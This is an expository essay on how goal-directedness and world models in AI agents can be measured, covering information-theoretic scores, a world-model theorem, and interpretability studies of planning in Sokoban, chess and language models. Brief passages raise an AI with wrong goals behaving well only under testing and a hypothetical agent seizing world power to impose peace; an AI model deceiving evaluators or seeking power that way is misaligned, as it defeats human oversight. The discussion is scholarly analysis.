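goal-directedness = max E[Σ (log₂ *m*(*d*) − log₂ (1/*n*))].

Here *d* is the system's choice, *m*(*d*) is the probability the model policy gives that choice, and *n* is the number of options. The sum runs over the system's decisions, E is the average over its actual behaviour, and the maximum is over the model policies. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, but base 2 gives the answer in bits.

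If the mouse takes the path to the cheese nine times in ten, the best model policy also takes it with probability 0.9. The score is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 1, or about 0.53.

| Probability of taking the path to the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 |

The last row is correct because a mouse that never takes the path to the cheese is as easy to predict from the cheese's location as one that always does, and is just as unlikely to be choosing by accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

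A mouse that always turns left scores 0, even though it is perfectly predictable, because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help predict its turns. But if the cheese were always on the left, the same mouse would score 1. The score depends on how much the conditions vary.

Scores add up over decisions, so a system that makes ten choices between two options can score up to 10 bits. This makes sense if the score measures how much evidence of a goal the behaviour provides, since success at an easy task provides less. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies for crossing a windy grid to a target beside a cliff, and found that the score fell by more than half as the target grew from one square to three. But when they used whichever utility function best fitted the behaviour, the score hardly changed. The policy always headed for the nearest squares of the target, so it looked like a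 system with a narrower goal.

They also prove that if a system's choices affect an end only through some intermediate outcome, the system will appear at least as goal-directed towards that outcome as towards the end. Suppose the traveller's choice of transport affects whether she gets to the wedding only by affecting whether she catches her flight. She will then score at least as high on their measure for the flight as for the wedding. To find out that the flight is only a means, someone would have to call off the wedding and see what she does, the kind of experiment Kenton and colleagues rely on.

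### If every behaviour maximises something

A well-known objection to defining goals by behaviour is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. It comes from a debate about coherence arguments, which try to show that agents with inconsistent preferences do badly by their own standards. Suppose someone would pay a pound to swap a bus ticket for a train ticket, a pound to swap the train ticket for a taxi voucher, and a pound to swap the voucher for the bus ticket. After all three swaps, she has her original ticket and is three pounds poorer. Some people have inferred that because a highly capable AI wouldn't make such mistakes, it would maximise expected utility and therefore be goal-directed.

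The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that the last step doesn't follow. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the robot does in each situation and 0 to anything else, but it isn't trying to bring anything about. The woman with the tickets also maximises such a function if the exchanges count as part of the outcome. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that his argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

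Grace (2021) also disagrees with Shah, arguing in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments do give a reason to expect AI systems to become more goal-directed. This is plausible for systems whose training rewards results. A delivery robot that drives in circles wastes fuel and scores badly, so training will tend to eliminate the circling. But rewarding results is an additional assumption, so Shah is still right that coherence alone doesn't imply goal-directedness.

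Anyone who identifies goals with patterns in behaviour therefore has to exclude utility functions that merely restate what a system does. MacDermott and colleagues do this by considering only goals defined over outcomes they choose in advance, which leave out the system's own actions. If they included the actions, every deterministic policy would get the highest possible score. The mouse that always turns left would score 1 bit for the supposed goal of turning left, although it scores 0 for the goal of reaching the cheese. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the outcomes, and a system may score low only because nobody thought to include the one it was pursuing.

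One can also require that attributing a goal make the behaviour simpler to describe. According to the reply to Shah, a program that models the twitching robot as a maximiser is longer than one that only describes the twitching, and predicts no better. Orseau and colleagues' method also lets the observer give shorter descriptions more weight. But the length of a description depends on the language used, which is also a problem for Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. In a close case such as the thermostat, the choice of language could determine whether the system counts as goal-directed.

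Changing the conditions is a more convincing test. The hypothesis that a mouse wants cheese implies something about what the mouse will do in a new situation, which may turn out to be false, whereas a utility function constructed from the robot's past movements implies nothing about what the robot will do there. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can be misleading when conditions change, and suggest that also applying it under the changed conditions might solve the problem.

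### Whether anyone can measure it objectively

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Several of their cases involve goals that are out of reach. In a maze without cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so a mouse that craves cheese may behave just like one that doesn't. A stone can't move, so it has no better or worse way of getting cheese. And if a mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns, we can't tell from its choice whether it wanted to fall in.

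These cases cause little trouble if the score measures evidence. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is 0 whenever the system can't affect the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but a mouse's behaviour in an empty maze provides no evidence about whether it wants cheese, and the experimenter can get evidence by adding cheese. The stone has only one option, so its score is log₂ 1 = 0. MacDermott and colleagues also say that a lack of evidence needn't mean the lack of a goal.

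Deciding how finely to describe a goal is harder. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may also want the cheese only if it can eat it today. The measure can compare such descriptions if they lead to different predictions. Suppose half the trials use mozzarella and half use cheddar. When the cheese is mozzarella, the mouse takes the path to it nine times in ten, but when the cheese is cheddar, the mouse chooses a path at random. The mouse scores 0.12 bits per trial for the goal of getting any cheese and 0.27 for the goal of getting mozzarella, so mozzarella is the better description.

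There will always be different descriptions of a system's goal that agree about every trial, and no measure can distinguish between them. Any hypothesis that goes beyond the data has the same problem. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the evidence never singles out one exact goal, but it can still rule out many.

In Rajcic and Søgaard's example, two mice each want to reach the cheese first and can see what the other does. If one turns away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best policy therefore depends on the other's, but the causal diagrams that MacDermott and colleagues use don't allow such loops. Methods from game theory can handle them, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer could treat the second mouse as a fixed part of the environment, though the resulting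 score might not hold once that mouse adapted. This seriously limits the measure's use where agents interact, but it doesn't show that the mice have no goals to measure, and Rajcic and Søgaard don't claim that it does.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it. They are right in that there is no score until somebody has chosen the outcomes, the options and the conditions. But anyone who makes the same choices will get the same score, which is 0.53 bits for the mouse that goes to the cheese nine times in ten. Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to keep such measures as tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where they fit.

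Looking inside a system doesn't necessarily reveal its goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this to show that networks can realise the same goal in too many different ways for a classifier to recognise it. They acknowledge that their choice of classifier may explain the result, which also doesn't rule out finding the goal by a method other than reading raw weights.

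### A table that acts perfectly

Suppose a robot mouse follows a table with two entries, which send it left if the cheese is on the left and right if the cheese is on the right. It scores 1 bit, the same as a mouse that forecasts where each path leads and picks the one with the cheese. By Dennett's criterion, both mice want the cheese as long as assuming that they do reliably predicts their behaviour. On the search view, only the mouse that forecasts is goal-directed.

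Suppose that on half the trials the experimenters install a visible turntable at the fork that sends anyone who goes left down the right-hand path, and vice versa. The forecasting mouse allows for the turntable and still scores 1. The robot gets the cheese on every ordinary trial but misses it on every turntable trial, so its score falls to 0. A robot with four entries would score 1 again, until the experimenters introduced a change that its entries didn't cover.

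Like the search view, Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes the robot with two entries, because the robot doesn't adapt to the turntable. But the definition doesn't require search, so a mouse that learned to deal with the turntable by trial and error, without forecasting anything, could meet it.

A table that covered every possible situation would behave exactly like a perfect searcher, so someone who only wanted to predict its behaviour could ignore the difference. With real systems, people want to predict behaviour in situations that nobody has tested, and past behaviour may not be enough. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* points out that a model of a system's goals will generalise best if it mirrors what causes the behaviour, which requires assumptions about how the system works inside. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal,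 Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more worrying reason to look inside, which is that an AI with the wrong goals might behave well in a test because doing so serves those goals.

Researchers could find out whether the difference matters by taking systems that score equally well on behavioural tests and inspecting them for signs of search. They would then predict which systems would still reach the goal after a change that none of the tests included. If the inspection improved their predictions, even someone who accepts Dennett's criterion would have reason to care about search. If researchers could predict the results just as well from a wider range of behavioural tests, there would be much less reason to make search part of the definition.

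## Whether pursuing many goals requires a model of the world

To search over outcomes, an agent needs a world model, meaning information it can use to predict what follows from each action in each state. An agent might reach its goals without searching if it has a trained reaction for every situation. The habitual traveller gets to the airport this way on most days, but she has only one goal. Reactions might not be enough for an agent with many different goals. If they were, success at many goals would be no evidence that an agent knows how its world works, let alone that it compares outcomes.

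Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that they apply it to learned simulators and video generators, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model. A 2025 theorem makes this last idea precise.

### Brooks's case against models

In the 1980s, a typical robot built an internal map of its surroundings, planned a route on the map and then moved. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) proposed doing without the map. He divided a robot's control system into parts that run side by side, each connecting perception directly to action, with little communication between them. One part might steer the robot away from obstacles while another makes it wander. These robots moved around ordinary offices without supervision.

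Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drinks cans from people's desks. One part of its control system found a can and drove the robot up to it, but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning. Herbert didn't need to store the fact that it had arrived, because it could detect this from the stopped wheels.

Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. A map takes effort to build and goes out of date when someone moves a chair, but a robot that looks again sees where the chair is now. In *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, Müller (2007) judged the approach promising for fully intelligent agents, though not for conscious ones. Since then, agents trained without an explicit world model have learned a wide range of tasks.

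The approach is limited because looking only reveals the present. A traveller on the platform can see whether today's train is late, but if she is booking a flight for next month, she has to know how often the train runs late.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned this point into a theorem. They proved that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, whatever its design or training. Their agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes a goal and everything that has happened so far and gives the next action. Two numbers describe how good it is:

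- The failure rate δ limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. Its chance of achieving any goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 72% of the time.
- The goal depth *n* is the largest number of successive sub-goals for which this guarantee holds. Cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger is a goal of depth 3.

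A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The robot does best if it picks the alternative more likely to work, so the proof treats its choice as a bet that reveals something about each alternative's chance of success.

Suppose a train is on time with probability 0.8, and a researcher who doesn't know this wants to find it out from an agent's choices. The researcher asks the agent to press either a red or a blue button and then take the train ten times. The agent achieves its goal if it presses red and at most *k* of the trains are on time, or if it presses blue and more than *k* are on time.

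| *k* | Chance that at most *k* are on time | Chance that more than *k* are on time | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | Blue |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | Blue |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Red |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | Red |

An agent that always chooses the better button switches from blue to red when *k* reaches 8. From this, the researcher can conclude that the train is on time about eight times in ten. The agent's first action is enough, so it doesn't have to travel. The researcher can recover a complete world model by asking similar questions about every action in every state.

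A less reliable agent gives a less precise answer. With δ = 0.1, the agent may press the worse button only if its chance of success is at least 90% of the other's. None of the rows above comes close to this, so the agent still switches at 8. With δ = 0.6, the threshold falls to 40%, so the agent could switch at 7, 8 or 9.

A robot that relies on looking, as Brooks recommended, cannot tell which button is right, because nothing it can observe beforehand will show how the next ten trains will run. It must either already know how they will run or guess.

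Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and other methods infer an agent's goal from its policy and a world model. The proof by Richens and colleagues completes this set of inferences by deriving the world model from the policy and its goals. An older result, the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), is famous for the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But Richens and colleagues point out that its standard for what counts as a model is very weak, because even a policy that takes the same action in every state could meet it.

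### How accurate the model must be

Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and P̂ the researcher's estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The table shows the largest possible error when P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. Each attempt in the bet takes two sub-goals, one for getting to the right place and acting, and one for the result.

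| Goal depth *n* | Attempts in the bet | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.075 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.024 |

The error shrinks with the square root of the depth, so a guarantee ten times as precise requires about a hundred times the depth. Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.9) on goals of depth 1,001 must still have a model accurate to within about 0.07.

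The agent can be ignorant of rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the error bound at *n* = 1,001 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.0015, which is larger than the probability. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the guarantee.

The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, that the agent sees the current state, and that it can get from any state to any other. The last assumption is a serious restriction, because many steps in real life are irreversible. The goals in the proof are also unusual, so the theorem wouldn't apply to an agent that was excellent at errands but poor at bets on ten trains. The agent doesn't need to be good at every possible goal, though, because the proof uses only a small set of these bets.

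### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount, and tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

They used a simpler bet, between a run of successes and a run of failures. If a train is on time with probability 0.8, seven punctual trains in a row are slightly more likely than a single late one (0.21 against 0.20), but eight in a row are less likely (0.17). So if a perfect agent bets on seven but not on eight, the probability must be between about 0.80 and 0.81.

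| Training steps | Average error with depth 10 | Average error with depth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 |
| 1,000 | 0.137 | 0.106 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.046 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 |

The recovered models became more accurate as the agents gained experience and as the bets became longer. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but low average failure seems to be enough to recover a model in practice.

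However, these agents were built to learn a world model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model known to be there. It doesn't test whether agents have a world model when they are trained without an explicit one.

### Immediate goals and changed worlds

An agent that acts only for the next moment doesn't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about how likely its actions are to work. Suppose a train and a taxi are equally likely to be on time. For an agent that cares only about its next journey, either choice is optimal, whether that chance is 1% or 99%. The agent has to know which action is best, but not how likely any action is to work. Brooks's robots mostly faced problems like this, since a robot about to hit a chair only needs to know which way to turn.

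An agent that must cope with changes to its environment needs to know more than one that only copes with new goals. Suppose a station board shows "late" whenever the train is late. For most goals, the agent only needs to know that the two go together. But if someone tampers with the board, the agent has to know that the delay causes the message and not the reverse. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved earlier that agents able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model.

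*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) identifies a further limit, which is that success at these bets requires an agent to know what each action would lead to, but not what would have happened if it had acted differently. For example, an agent may know exactly how often trains and taxis are late without knowing whether a taxi would have been on time on the day its train was late. If the same storm delays both, the taxi would probably have been late too, but the agent can win all its bets about trains and about taxis without knowing about the storm.

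### Chance and hidden states

The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random and always see the current state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

An agent can avoid revealing anything by choosing at random. If it tosses a coin to decide between the red and blue buttons, it will do at least half as well as the best possible agent for every *k*, and its choices won't depend on what the train is like. The extension therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. Cifuentes also proves that bets on unbroken runs are enough to recover the model, so the agent needs to be good at far fewer and simpler goals than the original theorem requires.

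The result for hidden states is surprising, because it applies even to an agent for which every place looks the same. Such an agent can't tell when it is at the station, and it may achieve its goal without finding out. But if it wanders at random for long enough, it will take the train ten times, and its chance of success then depends only on which button it pressed at the start. To press the right one, it needs to know how often the train is on time.

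This works only because the goals concern what really happens and have no deadline. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent that always observes the same thing wouldn't need to know anything about the train. A deadline might also make the result false, because wandering would no longer be a good strategy.

Nayebi studies bets about future observations instead and reaches a weaker conclusion. An agent that does well at these bets on average must remember enough to tell apart pasts that call for different bets. If a message an hour ago makes a delay more likely, the agent's memory has to reflect that message. But researchers can't always recover the true transition probabilities, because different hidden mechanisms may produce the same observations. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that isn't told which task or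 environment it faces. Any world model such an agent has must be in its memory of what has happened so far.

These results are compatible. An agent has to know about a feature of the world to the extent that its success depends on that feature.

### Having a model without using it

Suppose a designer works out the better button for every *k* and stores the answers in a table. An agent that looks up its answers in the table will pass all of the researcher's tests. The researcher will recover a probability of about 0.8 from the agent's choices, although the table doesn't contain that number and the agent never predicts anything.

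Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem therefore rules out an agent that is good at many long-term goals but has no information about how its world works. An agent that is good at these goals could still run on stored reactions, with the information spread across them.

Real agents are unlikely to store every answer because the table, like the full table of AIXI's actions, would be too large to build. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A real agent must therefore use something more compact, though not necessarily search.

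Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". The claim is true if it means that a general agent will end up with a world model, but developers don't have to build one in. At the puzzle game Sokoban, agents trained without an explicit model outperform MuZero, which plans with a learned model. These agents are the best ones for studying whether training can produce search that developers didn't build in.

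### Plans inside Sokoban players

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, which makes it important to think ahead. Because such moves can't be undone, the player can't reach some positions from others. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and researchers have to look inside the network for evidence.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested in several ways whether a network trained on 250 million moves, using only rewards, had learned to plan. They say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

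First, they trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal activity at a single square, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. These classifiers did much better than similar ones given only the board. The combined predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

Next, they made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level. The routes in its network became more accurate during the wait, as one would expect if the agent were still working on its plan. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that wouldn't work and then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues regard these examples as qualitative evidence that the agent evaluates plans.

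Finally, they changed the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one, and altered the network's activity to represent the long route instead. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, with results for random alterations of similar size in brackets.

| Route that the researchers changed | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
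|---|---|---|---|
| The player's | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| A box's | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

Changing the routes in the agent's network changed what it did, so the agent acts on those routes and they aren't just a by-product of its decisions.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a similar network builds its plans. For each direction, parts of the network record the squares from which a box will move that way. The network builds a route in four steps:

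1. It marks possible first moves next to the boxes and possible last moves next to the targets.
2. It extends these paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. When a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps, which lets another route take over.
4. If two routes for a box remain, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other.

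To extend a path, the network has to encode where a box ends up after each push. The network learned this part of a world model without being given one. When Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased the memory of the 59 channels that store routes, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. When they made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks.

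This is strong evidence of search, because the network generates candidate routes, rejects those that don't work and chooses among the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser in Hubinger's sense. It ranks routes slightly differently from its training reward, which subtracted 0.1 for every step. It doesn't record a route's length, but it usually chooses short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

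In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) partly checked the study by Bush and colleagues. They gave a team of AI agents the game, a trained network and the question of whether it plans, but not the original findings. On average, the agents rediscovered 8.33 of the 11 findings, but they missed that the network plans in both directions. The original study had been public for more than a year, so the agents' underlying models might have been trained on it. But other AI research systems recovered at most about a fifth of the findings, which suggests that memory alone doesn't explain the result.

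These studies show that training without an explicit model can produce search. But every level of Sokoban has the same kind of goal, so the studies don't show that an agent needs search to pursue many goals.

### Chess without explicit search

Chess seems to provide evidence on the other side. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to estimate the chance of winning after any legal move. It had 270 million parameters and learned from 10 million games that the chess program Stockfish had annotated. It played the move with the highest estimate, without exploring any replies, and reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level.

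Stockfish had searched through the positions to produce the estimates that the network learned from, so the result doesn't show that chess requires no search. The researchers later retitled the paper *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, which is more accurate because the computation for planning was done in advance, during training. The network also ranked its moves by a predicted outcome, so it was closer to the forecasting traveller than to the habitual one, even though it didn't search ahead.

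Later in 2024, Monroe and Chalmers described the Chessformer, which roughly matched this result with a thirtieth of the computation. Explicit search still helps. When Schultz and colleagues trained language models to play board games, adding search made the models considerably stronger.

A network that does no explicit search may still look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) examined the network from the program Leela Chess Zero without the tree search that normally accompanies it. They used puzzles in which the best first move depends on a later move by the same player. Disrupting the network's activity on the later move's destination square harmed its choice of first move much more than disrupting its activity on most other squares. A simple classifier could predict the later move from the network's activity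 with 92% accuracy.

The network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. As Bush and colleagues note, this is evidence of look-ahead but not of a wider ability to plan. The network might compare several continuations, as in Sokoban, or it might recognise a familiar combination of moves all at once. The experiments don't rule out the second explanation.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

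Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often selects a rhyme before it reaches the end of a line, even though it writes one word at a time. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Its internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings before it had written any of the second line.

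The researchers then changed this activity. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", although that word didn't rhyme. They tried such insertions in 25 poems, and about 70% worked.

The model chooses means in a simple sense, because it selects the earlier words of the line to lead up to the last one. Having two candidate endings also resembles the first step of a search. But the experiment doesn't show that the model predicts how each line would turn out and picks the better one. Taufeeque and colleagues add that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompts researchers examined, whereas their account of the Sokoban network covers every level. A couplet is also very short, so this is weak evidence about how a model would pursue a long-term goal.

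### How to tell whether an agent uses its model

Researchers could test whether an agent consults a single world model by altering one fact in it. Suppose an agent can pursue hundreds of goals that involve travel, and researchers find where its network represents how often the train is late. They change this so that the network represents delays as very likely. If the agent uses this information to compare outcomes, it should start avoiding the train whenever a delay matters, even for goals it wasn't trained on, and keep taking it when a delay doesn't matter. If the agent instead has a separate reaction for each goal, changing one will leave most of the others as they were, even though researchers could recover the same world model from its choices.

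The Sokoban experiments come close to this, but most of them changed particular plans, not the information about how boxes move. An experiment could alter the network's representation of what one kind of push does and check whether all its plans change accordingly. Repeating this experiment with agents that have many kinds of goals would show whether search becomes more common as the range of goals grows.

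To test whether Brooks was right outside the theorem's assumptions, researchers would need environments with deadlines, irreversible mistakes and frequent chances to look again. They could train agents there without an explicit model, then compare the agents' success with how accurately the environment's probabilities can be recovered from the agents' choices or internal activity. An agent that reliably achieved many new long-term goals while encoding almost nothing about the consequences of its actions would show that Brooks was right. If success always correlated with the accuracy of the recovered model, that would suggest that the theorem's conclusion holds well beyond the assumptions of its proof.

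## Choosing means with limited time and knowledge

Even an agent that knows exactly how its world works can't compare every plan. With ten choices at each of twenty steps, there are 10^20 plans, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years. A good heuristic can rule out most plans in advance, but the agent still has to decide when to stop looking.

### Settling for good enough

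Herbert Simon, who developed the General Problem Solver with Newell, argued in the 1950s that people mostly don't look for the best option. They decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets this standard. Simon called this satisficing. It was part of his theory of bounded rationality, which concerns how agents with limited information, time and computing power can choose sensibly.

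Suppose the traveller needs a hotel room in Oxford. Room values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each check subtracts 2 from her result. The table shows her average result with three different standards.

| Takes the first room worth at least | Rooms checked | Value of the room | Value minus cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 75 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

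The best rule is to accept the first room worth at least 80. One room in five is better than that, by 10 on average, so if she already had a room worth 80, checking another would gain her 2 on average, which is what the check costs. If she inspected 200 rooms to find the best, she would spend 400 on inspections to get a room worth about 99.5.

In this example, satisficing is the optimal policy once the cost of searching is included. But the traveller can work out the standard of 80 only because she knows how much rooms vary. Simon was interested in people who don't know this, and who raise their standard when good options are easy to find and lower it when they aren't. A rough standard may serve them well enough. Setting it 20 too low leaves the traveller only 5 worse off, though setting it 15 too high leaves her 22.5 worse off.

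### When to stop thinking

The station board was worth checking only if the traveller lost less than 11 by doing so, and the same reasoning applies to thinking. Suppose there is no board, but she can try to work out from the weather whether the train will be late. How much this is worth depends on how reliable her conclusion would be.

| Chance that her conclusion is right | Value of working it out |
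|---|---|
| 100% | 11 |
| 75% | 4.25 |
| 60% | 0.20 |
| 55% | 0 |

In the last row, she should take the train even if she concludes it will be late, because her conclusion is too unreliable to justify the taxi fare.

Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied this idea to computer programs. They treated each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the program's choice, minus the loss caused by the delay. A chess program with only one legal move should play it immediately, however difficult the position is. Estimating the value of a computation also takes time, as does deciding whether that estimate is worth making. A real agent has to stop this regress somewhere, usually with a quick rule based on past experience.

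Some agents do better with less intelligence. Bostrom's example is the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good shows that an expected utility maximiser never does worse by getting free information. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* explains that the agent could always ignore the information and act as it would have without it. But the theorem assumes that the agent doesn't value ignorance for its own sake and that nobody else can foresee how it will respond to what it learns.

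### Keeping to a plan

In the 1980s, Michael Bratman argued that people with limited time need settled plans as well as beliefs and desires. Once the traveller has decided to take the train, she can ask her sister to meet it, and she doesn't have to consider options that conflict with her plan. The plan can leave details open, such as which carriage to sit in. She should reconsider if she hears about a strike, but not just because she sees a taxi.

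One objection is that it seems irrational to stick to a plan when something else would be better. Bratman replies that people should judge their habits of reconsidering by how well those habits work overall. A traveller who rarely reconsiders will sometimes miss a better option, but she may still do better than one who is always recalculating. This reply is convincing when finding the better option takes time, but less so when she already knows what it is.

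Keeping to a plan can benefit even an agent that calculates instantly. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent that wants only paperclips. Sia will have the chance to hand over one paperclip. An infallible predictor has already given Sia 100 paperclips if it predicted that Sia would hand one over, and none otherwise. Sia will learn the prediction before choosing, unless it gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning it.

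If Sia recalculates after learning the prediction, it will keep the one paperclip, since handing it over can't affect what it has already received. The predictor will have foreseen this, so Sia will end up with nothing. Gallow supposes that Sia chooses whichever act it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. If it doesn't know the prediction, it will hand over the paperclip, because that would be a sign that it has been lucky. Sia therefore gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, hands over one more and finishes with 9. An agent that could commit itself to handing over the paperclip whatever it learned would finish with 99. Free information harms Sia because the predictor can foresee its response, which Good's theorem assumes nobody can do.

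### Whether means have weight of their own

The essay *Why powerful instrumental reasoning is by default misaligned* challenges a strong version of the common assumption that an instrumental reasoner prefers some means over others only because they work better. It argues that designers can limit how widely an agent reasons, that following rules or virtues can work better than calculating each case, and that an agent's actions change the agent that will act later.

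The essay's example of limited reasoning is a coffee-making AI that considers only the kitchen, so it never makes plans involving the global supply chain. Designers could also limit how far ahead it looks. These limits rule out many means, but only because the AI doesn't consider what they would achieve. It would still judge any action in the kitchen entirely by its results, so it might unplug the fridge if that made the water boil faster.

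An agent that makes mistakes when it calculates can do better by following rules. Suppose an agent makes 100 deals and earns 10 from each if it keeps its word. In 5 of them it could earn 20 by breaking its word. If it judges case by case, it spots these 5 but also wrongly breaks its word in 10 others, losing 20 each time. It then earns 850 + 100 − 200 = 750, while an agent that always keeps its word earns 1,000. An agent that never misjudged a case would earn 1,050, so honesty is the better policy for the first agent because it misjudges some cases. If others could tell in advance which agents were trustworthy, honesty might be better even for the agent that never misjudges, since nobody would make deals with it if it were willing to break its word.

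The argument about later selves draws on Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's work on embedded agency, in which an agent is part of the environment it acts on, whereas AIXI acts on its environment from outside. In the essay's example, Anton can get a free laptop from Beta if his current one is at least five years old. It is only four years old, so he would have to lie. Suppose the new laptop is worth 50 to him, and there is a 10% chance that Beta will find out, in which case he would lose 100. Lying then has an expected value of 50 − (10% × 100) = 40, compared with 0 for telling the truth.

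An embedded Anton would also consider how lying might change him. Suppose it would make him 10 percentage points more likely to lie on each of 20 later occasions, and each of those lies would leave him 30 worse off on average. That adds an expected loss of 60, so lying is now worth −20 and he should tell the truth. With only 10 later occasions, lying would be worth 10 and he should lie. The effect on his later self is one more consequence to count, and someone who left it out would be making a mistake in the calculation rather than using a different kind of reasoning.

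The essay also suggests that Anton might want to use this choice to become more honest, in which case honesty is one of his ends. It gives a similar example of an agent that wants global peace. The agent might plan to conquer the world and then impose peace, but the essay argues that it would do better to pursue peace peacefully, because seizing power would make its later self more violent. This depends on whether using force changes the agent. People form habits by acting, but a program that no longer learns may be no more violent after using force than before. The agent has a better reason to avoid violence if its goal includes peace now, because violence would then be a failure to achieve that goal. That reason doesn't apply if it wants peace only a century from now.

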